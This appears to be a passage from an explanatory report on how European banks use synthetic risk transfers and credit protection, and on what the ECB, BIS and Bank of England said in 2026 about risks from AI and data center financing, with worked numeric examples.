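With credit insurance, the bank keeps the loan and pays an insurer a premium. The insurer compensates the bank if the borrower defaults, but usually hands over no money in advance. The bank therefore depends on the insurer's ability to pay and on the policy covering the cause of the default.

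A credit default swap is a derivative that works in a similar way. The bank pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a named company defaults. Investors mostly trade these contracts on large companies, so a bank is unlikely to find one on a special purpose vehicle that owns a single data center. It could buy one on the tenant instead, but if the tenant lawfully delayed its rent, the vehicle might default while the tenant remained solvent, and the swap would pay nothing.

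Synthetic risk transfers usually cover a whole pool of loans. The bank keeps the loans and the customers, and pays an investor to bear part of the losses. The investor normally provides the money to cover those losses at the start, unlike most insurers, so the bank does not have to collect it in a crisis.

### A synthetic transfer in numbers

*The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers* (2026), an article in the BIS's quarterly review, gives an example of a bank with €1 billion of loans. The bank divides the losses into three layers, called tranches. It bears the first €10 million, an investor bears the next €70 million, and the bank bears any further losses.

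The investor buys a note from the bank for €70 million. Each year the bank pays the investor a 7% premium, or €4.9 million, plus a market rate of interest on the cash. If losses reach the investor's tranche, the bank repays less on the note. The table shows how the bank and the investor would share losses of different sizes.

| Loss on the loans (€ million) | Investor bears (€ million) | Bank bears (€ million) |
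|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 80 | 70 | 10 |
| 150 | 70 | 80 |

The bank also needs less capital. In the example, the loans have a risk weight of 65%, meaning that each €100 of loans counts as €65 of risk-weighted assets, and the bank holds capital equal to 12.5% of those assets. Before the transfer it needs:

€1,000 million × 65% × 12.5% ≈ €81 million

Afterwards, the investor's tranche requires no capital. The bank's €920 million senior tranche, which loses money last, has a risk weight of only 15%. The €10 million first-loss tranche has a weight of 1,250%, because it is very likely to lose money:

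(€920 million × 15% + €10 million × 1,250%) × 12.5% ≈ €33 million

The transfer frees about €48 million of capital for €4.9 million a year, or roughly 10% of the amount freed. That is close to the return on equity that the ECB reported for significant banks in early 2026. If capital relief were the only benefit, the bank would need to earn more than 10% on the freed capital to profit, but it also gets protection against losses.

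That protection works best for a pool of many unrelated loans, which is unlikely to lose more than 8% of its value. Suppose the pool consists of ten data center loans of €100 million each. If three borrowers that share a tenant default and the bank recovers half of what they owe, the loss is €150 million, as in the table's last row. The bank bears €80 million of it. Without the transfer, it would have borne all €150 million, but it would also have held more capital, enough to cover 54% of the loss. If it has used the freed capital for new lending, the €33 million it still holds against the pool covers 41% of its €80 million loss. Supervisors may therefore demand more capital for such a concentrated pool than the example assumes.

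A larger tranche for the investor would protect the bank better. According to Osberghaus and Schepens's *Synthetic but how much risk transfer*, the investor in a typical euro area transfer bears all losses up to 15% of the pool. With a tranche of that size, the bank would lose nothing in this case. But where the economists could observe the price, investors charged between 7% and 13% of the tranche a year. At 10%, a €150 million tranche would cost €15 million a year, half of the €30 million that the bank in the BIS example earns on its loans after funding costs.

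### How the risk can return

The investor may have borrowed the money. Suppose a fund pays for the €70 million note with €35 million of its own and €35 million from a second bank. After a €150 million loss, the note is worthless, but the first bank is still protected because it already has the cash. The fund still owes the second bank €35 million. If it cannot repay any of that, the two banks together lose €115 million and the fund's investors lose €35 million.

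The European Systemic Risk Board has called such arrangements "circles of risk". The BIS article described them as modest so far and gave a rough estimate of €10 billion for all such borrowing. Banks that accept these notes as collateral typically lend only 40–60% of the notes' value, demand more collateral when prices fall and can often claim the fund's other assets.

An investor's lender can also be the bank that bought the protection. Using AnaCredit, Osberghaus and Schepens found that banks were 57–66% more likely to arrange a transfer with an investor they also lent to. This does not prove that the loans paid for the notes, because banks may prefer investors they know. The investors' bank debt rose slightly in the months before a deal, but there were too few cases to measure the increase precisely.

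A fund that protects a bank against data center losses may also have lent to data centers. The BIS article noted that some pools include loans to companies that the investor owns or finances. An AI slump would then reduce the value of the fund's other assets just as it lost money on the note, and the fund might default on the loans it took from banks.

Risk can also return when a contract ends. If the bank in the example still has the loans and cannot renew its protection, it needs the €48 million of capital again. If investors double the premium to 14%, renewal costs €9.8 million a year, about a third of the bank's income from the loans. Banks usually match the length of the protection to that of the loans, so the danger is greatest for banks that rely on new transfers to keep lending. The market has held up well in short periods of turmoil but has not yet faced a long credit downturn.

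### Less reason to watch the borrower

Osberghaus and Schepens also compared how often different banks updated their estimates of the same company's probability of default. Banks that had transferred the risk updated their estimates 12–28% less often. If they had transferred their whole exposure to the company, the chance and size of an update fell by 35–70%. Banks became less likely to record that a borrower had weakened after they transferred the risk, but no less likely to record an improvement.

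The economists concluded that banks had less reason to monitor borrowers once investors bore the losses. The BIS article expressed less concern, because the bank keeps the senior tranche and EU rules require it to retain a stake. The article also found no evidence that banks had made worse loans. But a data center loan can deteriorate long after the bank approves it, for instance when a tenant sends a notice like Oracle's.

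Banks also choose which loans to include. Osberghaus and Schepens found that they preferred loans with high capital requirements relative to their actual risk. A bank that has transferred billions of euros of risk may therefore still hold its riskiest loans. Osberghaus and Schepens also found that banks used the freed capital for new lending, so their capital ratios did not rise.

*Recycling Risk* (Cortes, Fernandez Dionis and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, added that investors seeking high returns might tolerate weaker lending standards. Like the BIS article, it judged the immediate danger limited because the market was small and the rules had become stricter since 2008.

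### What the ECB asked about the protection

In February, the ECB and the ESRB (2026) published a joint study of banks and non-banks, but it did not examine non-banks as sellers of credit protection. In March, the ECB told banks to identify who was lending to the investors in their risk transfers, according to the news report *ECB Tells Banks to Identify the Leverage Providers on SRT Deals*. The ECB declined to comment. The information would help it find cases where the transferred risk returns to banks through loans to those investors. The issuing bank may already know who the lenders are, because it often has to approve them.

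The November 2026 Financial Stability Review included a box on the subject, Storz (2026), *Bank reliance on credit protection providers via synthetic risk transfers*. According to Jakubowski (2026), *ECB warns of growing risks from €630bn synthetic credit transfer market*, the ECB warned that euro area banks increasingly depended on non-banks to protect them against losses on about €630 billion of loans. That is about ten times the ECB's estimate of lending to AI firms, so most of the protected loans must be to other borrowers.

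The sum at risk is much smaller than €630 billion, because investors cover only a slice of each pool. The BIS article estimated that transfers had raised the CET1 ratios of 44 banks in Europe, Canada and Japan by an average of 0.43 percentage points. Most of the banks could manage if all their protection expired. At a few, the benefit exceeded one percentage point, and these banks would have the most difficulty if investors withdrew from the market.

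### The Bank of England asks about empty buildings

The Bank of England had asked lenders and others in the market about data center loans, Eastmoney reported, citing a story of 5 November. It was particularly interested in loans made before any tenant had signed a lease, known as speculative financing.

On an ordinary data center loan, the bank can assess a named tenant, but on a speculative loan it has to predict whether anyone will want the building in two or three years, and at what rent. If a developer borrows €500 million at 7% and finds no tenant, each empty year adds €35 million in interest. A lender might accept that risk for a site with a scarce grid connection, but a slump in AI could leave many such buildings empty at once.

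This question was more specific than anything Bloomberg reported about the ECB's requests in February. The Bank of England had been examining data center lending since 2025, while the ECB's questions were first reported in February 2026. However, the ECB was considering inspections that would check banks' answers against their loan files, whereas Eastmoney's account of the British inquiry mentions only questions.

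### The $4 trillion estimate

On 26 November, the Bank of England published an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX had together borrowed or promised to pay just over $4 trillion, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. The total included leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of it could spread through the financial system.

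The $4 trillion is not a forecast of losses, and much of it is not due soon. For example, a company that signs a 15-year lease pays the rent over 15 years. By comparison, the Bank of England expected hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade bonds issued worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

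The ECB's €62 billion figure for bank lending is more useful for estimating banks' losses, while the Bank of England's figure is more useful for judging whether a tenant can pay its rent. A company that has signed dozens of leases may struggle to pay all of them if its revenue is lower than expected, and a bank that looks only at the lease on the building it financed would miss this risk.

On the same day, the Bank of England planned to lower capital floors while keeping its 13% benchmark for major banks, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). It did not respond to the risk by demanding more capital from banks in general. The ECB had also kept its requirements broadly stable a week earlier.

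### Pledging the same asset twice

In January, BIS economists called the risks of the AI boom moderate. In the autumn, the BIS warned that borrowers might pledge the same asset to several lenders because too little is disclosed about the terms of data center deals, Eastmoney reported.

For example, a company might pledge chips worth €100 million to a bank for a €60 million loan. Another company in the same group then pledges the same chips to a private credit fund for a €50 million loan. Each lender thinks its loan is well covered, but together they have lent €110 million. If the group fails and the chips sell for €70 million, a bank with the first claim recovers everything and the fund gets €10 million. If the lenders disagree about who has the first claim, the chips may lose much of their value before anyone can sell them.

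Double pledging is harder with buildings, because a lender can usually check a land registry for earlier mortgages. Records of claims on chips and rental income are less complete and vary between countries. The risk also exists in other industries. After the car-parts maker First Brands collapsed in 2025, its advisers investigated whether it had raised money more than once against the same customer invoices.

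The BIS warned that the same collateral could be pledged to more than one lender. The reported plan for ECB inspections doesn't cover this risk, only how banks value collateral. The BIS does not supervise banks and cannot examine their loans. The ECB could ask each bank for the serial numbers of the chips it has lent against and look for duplicates, but it would miss a second pledge to a private credit fund unless the fund had pledged its loan to a bank that the ECB supervises.

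## November and December 2026: the ECB's published assessment and its next priorities

In November 2026 the ECB warned in its own name that AI firms' debts were growing and hard to assess, but judged that euro area banks had little direct exposure to them. ECB Banking Supervision published its priorities for 2027–29 the same month. In its summary, it asked banks to manage the risks of dealing with higher-risk non-banks but did not mention lending to AI firms or data centers.

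### Lagarde's letter to Parliament

On 6 November, Lagarde replied by letter to Eero Heinäluoma and Jonás Fernández, two members of the European Parliament. She wrote as head of the central bank, so the letter is about interest rates and the financial system as a whole rather than the supervision of individual banks (Lagarde, 2026).

Lagarde wrote that firms in the AI supply chain "now rely heavily on external financing". A year earlier, the ECB had found that profits still covered a large part of AI spending. The two statements may not cover exactly the same companies, but the ECB had become more concerned about debt.

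Lagarde called the firms' off-balance-sheet commitments to lease or buy AI infrastructure "debt-like". Accounting rules generally treat a lease as a liability only once the tenant can use the building.

Suppose a technology company owes $80 billion and earns $60 billion a year before interest, tax and depreciation. It has also signed leases worth $120 billion on data centers that are still under construction. Its debt is 1.3 times its earnings, but 3.3 times if the leases count as debt. As the buildings open, its reported liabilities will rise by up to $120 billion even if it never borrows again. The buildings should also bring in revenue, so the higher ratio overstates the risk if customers come, but the company owes the rent even if they don't.

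### How much growth investors expect

Lagarde noted that share prices and AI investment increasingly depended on ambitious profit forecasts. Analysts expected earnings per share in the technology part of the S&P 500 to grow by around 45% a year over the next three to five years. Compounded, that means:

after three years: 1.45³ ≈ 3.0 times today's earnings

after five years: 1.45⁵ ≈ 6.4 times today's earnings

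If earnings grew by 20% a year instead, they would be about 2.5 times today's level after five years. That would be excellent growth in most industries, but earnings would still be 61% lower than the analysts expected. Share prices would not necessarily fall by as much, because investors may never have fully believed the forecasts. Still, prices could fall a long way while the companies remained very profitable and paid all their debts.

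Markets had already reacted to disappointing results and investment plans at large American technology firms. Lagarde took this as a sign that investors remained sensitive to any change in the expected returns on AI.

### Why shares may matter more than debt

Lagarde expected falling share prices and market contagion to matter more for the euro area than AI-related debt, because holdings of that debt were still low. Debt also tends to lose less value than shares.

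The following table gives a hypothetical example of a pension fund with €1 billion of assets, of which €130 million depends on AI. The private loans lose value because some borrowers default. The bonds lose value without any defaults, because they pay 4% a year for another ten years and investors now demand 5%. A buyer will therefore pay only about 92% of their original price.

| Investment | Amount (€ million) | Fall in value | Loss (€ million) |
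|---|---|---|---|
| American technology shares | 80 | 40% | 32.0 |
| Hyperscaler bonds | 30 | 7.7% | 2.3 |
| Private loans to data centers | 20 | 20% | 4.0 |
| Total | 130 | | 38.3 |

Shares account for more than four-fifths of the loss. The bond loss may also be temporary, since a fund that can wait ten years will be repaid in full if the companies survive.

Banks own relatively few shares and make many loans, so a bank that had lent heavily to data centers could lose far more on those loans than on shares.

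### Hyperscalers' bonds in euros

American technology companies have been selling bonds in euros as well as dollars. This gives them access to more investors, but European governments and companies want to borrow from them too. If a pension fund buys an Alphabet bond with money it would otherwise have lent to Italy, Italy may have to offer a higher interest rate.

Lagarde found little evidence of this so far. The large bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' own borrowing costs in both currencies, but had only small and temporary effects on the timing and price of similar companies' bonds, and no significant effect on government bond yields. Lagarde cited an ECB blog post of 31 August by Duquerroy and three colleagues for this analysis. Euro area investors had bought the new bonds without difficulty and also increased their holdings of government bonds.

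Government borrowing costs had risen considerably by November, but in its Financial Stability Review the ECB attributed the increase to higher inflation and growing worries about public finances. A small effect from technology bonds would be hard to detect among these other causes.

The sales may also help other borrowers. Lagarde suggested that well-known technology companies could attract new investors to the euro bond market, who might then buy European companies' bonds too. She did not propose limiting the sales. She mainly advised governments to keep their finances sound. She also supported further integration of Europe's capital markets, so that more of the roughly €1.4 trillion that European households save each year could finance investment.

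She was less certain about the future, because AI-related bond sales were at an early stage and firms other than the hyperscalers were likely to join in. Some of those firms will probably be less profitable than Alphabet or Microsoft, which would make their bonds riskier.

A bank can be affected even if it owns none of these bonds. Large companies usually keep unused credit lines at banks and may draw on them when bond investors stop lending, as many companies did in March 2020. Suppose a bank has promised a technology company a €500 million credit line that neither expects to be used. If investors stop buying the company's bonds because they doubt its AI plans, the bank may have to lend it the whole amount just as the company's credit weakens.

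### The November Financial Stability Review

The ECB published the Review on 18 November. In the foreword, Vice-President Boris Vujčić singled out AI and government debt as growing exposures that deserved attention. The ECB considered some non-banks more vulnerable than banks. Vujčić wrote that even if a fall in AI-related assets did not materially affect banks, they could suffer through their strong links with non-banks.

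The ECB made three similar judgments that month, but they covered different things:

- Lagarde's letter concerned AI-related debt held by anyone in the euro area, including insurers and investment funds.
- Vujčić's foreword concerned banks only, but covered all AI-related assets, including shares.
- The ECB's overview for finance ministers concerned banks' direct funding of companies that supply AI, which it put at about €62 billion.

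All three point to a small direct exposure, but none of them measures the links with non-banks that Vujčić emphasized.

The Review also included a box titled *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026) and another on large technology companies in the euro bond market. Elsewhere in the Review, the ECB warned that AI firms' need for outside money was increasingly linking different markets. An investor's shares, bonds and private loans can all depend on the same company, which makes them less diversified than they appear. In the pension fund example, Microsoft might be the fund's largest shareholding, the issuer of some of its bonds and the tenant of a data center it helped to finance.

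### AI optimism and the energy shock

The ECB thought optimism about AI was supporting economic growth and financial markets, partly offsetting the damage from disrupted energy supplies. Disappointment with AI could therefore hurt companies that have nothing to do with it, such as a furniture maker with high energy bills whose customers spend less when share prices fall.

At the same time, major central banks were raising interest rates and company insolvencies were increasing. In its overview for finance ministers, the ECB reported that higher government bond yields were already raising banks' funding costs. Banks could handle any one of these problems more easily than all of them combined with a slump in AI.

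The banks do have room to absorb losses. According to the same overview, they were paying out around half of their profits in dividends and share buybacks. In a crisis they could keep more of this money, and the ECB could press them to do so, as it did in 2020. But retained profits build up over months, so they would do little to help a bank that ran short of cash in a week.

### How far the dot-com comparison goes

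In the Review, the ECB compared the AI boom with the dot-com bubble, the surge in internet shares that ended in 2000. It warned that a wave of large initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public, could signal late-cycle exuberance and leave markets vulnerable to an abrupt selloff, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026).

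Many IPOs at once can be a sign that shares are overpriced, because owners have a reason to sell when they think the price is high. But AI companies also need money for data centers, and selling shares is safer for their lenders than borrowing more. If a company raises €20 billion from new shareholders and spends it on a data center, the shareholders bear the first €20 billion of losses. An IPO can therefore increase the risk to investors while reducing the risk to banks.

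One difference from 2000 is the growth of index funds, which buy the shares in a market index whatever their price. The ECB covered the risks from large IPOs, share sales and such passive investing in a special feature of the Review. Suppose a company worth €1 trillion sells 5% of its shares, and index funds own 20% of the market. When the company joins the index, the funds have to buy about €10 billion of its shares (20% of €50 billion). If the founders and early investors later make another 45% available for trading, the funds have to buy about €90 billion more. They would mostly pay by selling other companies' shares. People saving for retirement through such a fund may come to own more AI shares without choosing to.

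Rising interest rates are another similarity. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate by 1.75 percentage points between June 1999 and May 2000, around the time internet shares peaked. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits the most. At an interest rate of 5%, a profit of €100 due in ten years is worth about €61 today. At 6% it is worth about €56, a fall of 9%. The same rate rise reduces the value of a profit due in one year by less than 1%. Shares whose price depends on profits in the 2030s are therefore especially sensitive to higher rates.

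The comparison is weaker for the companies themselves, because the hyperscalers' profits, which the ECB had stressed a year earlier, make them much more likely to survive a slump. Young AI companies that depend on new investment look more like the internet firms of 2000, and some of them rent space in data centers.

The telecommunications companies of the same period may be a better comparison for a bank, because they borrowed heavily to build networks before they had the customers to pay for them. European phone companies promised more than €100 billion for mobile licenses alone. By the end of 2002, France Télécom had debts of almost €70 billion. It avoided default partly by selling €15 billion of new shares in 2003, of which the French state bought €9 billion. The American company WorldCom had no such rescuer and went bankrupt in 2002, causing large losses for its lenders.

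Both companies had built networks that people kept using. How their lenders fared depended largely on whether someone was willing to put in more money. The sponsor of a data center usually has no duty to do so once the building is finished.

### The supervisors' priorities for 2027–29

The day after the Review, ECB Banking Supervision published its *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026) and a press release announcing that capital requirements would stay broadly stable for 2027. The two main aims, financial and operational resilience, were almost the same as in the previous plan.

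The following table compares the previous plan with the summary of the new one on the ECB's *Priorities & risks* page.

| Subject | Plan for 2026–28 | Summary for 2027–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Lending standards | Sound standards, and interest rates that reflect risk | The same, and management of risks from higher-risk non-banks |
| Technology | More reliable operations and computer systems | The same, and the challenges of emerging technologies |
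| Banks' own use of AI | Separate longer-term work, including workshops on generative AI | Part of technology risk, without naming AI |
| Loans to AI firms or data centers | Not named | Not named |

The summary is much shorter than the previous plan, so an addition is better evidence of a change than an omission. The most relevant addition is the reference to higher-risk non-banks. In its plan for 2026–28, the ECB described banks' growing links with non-banks as a risk but did not mention non-banks in the objective for lending standards. Its first priority now includes an expectation that banks manage that risk.

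This fits the warning in the Review, published a day earlier, that trouble could reach banks through non-banks. The ECB did not say in the summary which non-banks it considered higher-risk, but private credit funds and hedge funds are likely candidates because both often invest with borrowed money. A bank that had lent to a fund with many data center loans would probably have to show that it knew what the fund owned and how much the fund had borrowed elsewhere.

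Direct loans to data centers would still come only under the general demand for sound lending standards, as in the previous plan.

The ECB also changed its approach to banks' own use of AI, which the previous plan treated as a separate subject that supervisors still needed to learn about. In the new summary, the ECB asks banks to have digital strategies, governance and risk controls that balance innovation with evolving threats, and lists this alongside operational resilience. Supervisors may now be ready to treat AI as part of their ordinary technology checks, especially after finding widespread weaknesses in banks' computer systems.

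### What could happen in 2027

The summary gives no dates and does not list individual reviews, so the 2026–28 plan is still the clearest guide to the ECB's work on lending. The inspections and pricing checks planned to follow the review of new loans will probably take place mostly in 2027.

The ECB could therefore inspect some data center loans without announcing a new program. If the review of new lending showed that a bank had relaxed its terms for property or infrastructure loans, inspectors could include data center loans in their sample. This would be simpler than a separate review but less useful for comparing banks, because inspectors might study ten data center loans at one bank and none at another.

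The ECB reviews its priorities every year and can also adjust them at any time if changing risks justify it. If a large data center tenant defaulted in March 2027, for instance, the ECB could adjust its priorities then instead of waiting until November. However, it has promised banks that its supervision will be predictable.

Banks may learn of an inspection from the yearly outline that supervisors send them, but the ECB does not usually announce publicly which banks it will inspect.

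### What Parliament can ask

The European Parliament is one of the few places where outsiders can question supervisors about this work. Buch appeared before its Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs on 1 December (ECB, *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*, 2026). The committee's chair, Aurore Lalucq, had forwarded the two members' letter to Lagarde.

Buch cannot discuss confidential information about a particular bank at a public hearing. The regulation that created the supervisory system allows the committee's chair and vice-chairs to hold confidential talks with her when Parliament needs such talks to do its job. Members can also send the ECB written questions, as Heinäluoma and Fernández did.

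Members could avoid most of the confidentiality problem by asking about the distribution of lending: how many banks have committed more than a tenth of their capital to AI firms and data centers, and how much of that lending depends on the five largest tenants. The ECB could answer with totals that identify no bank, provided each group is large enough. It would first need to collect figures on data centers financed through special purpose vehicles, which its published estimate leaves out.
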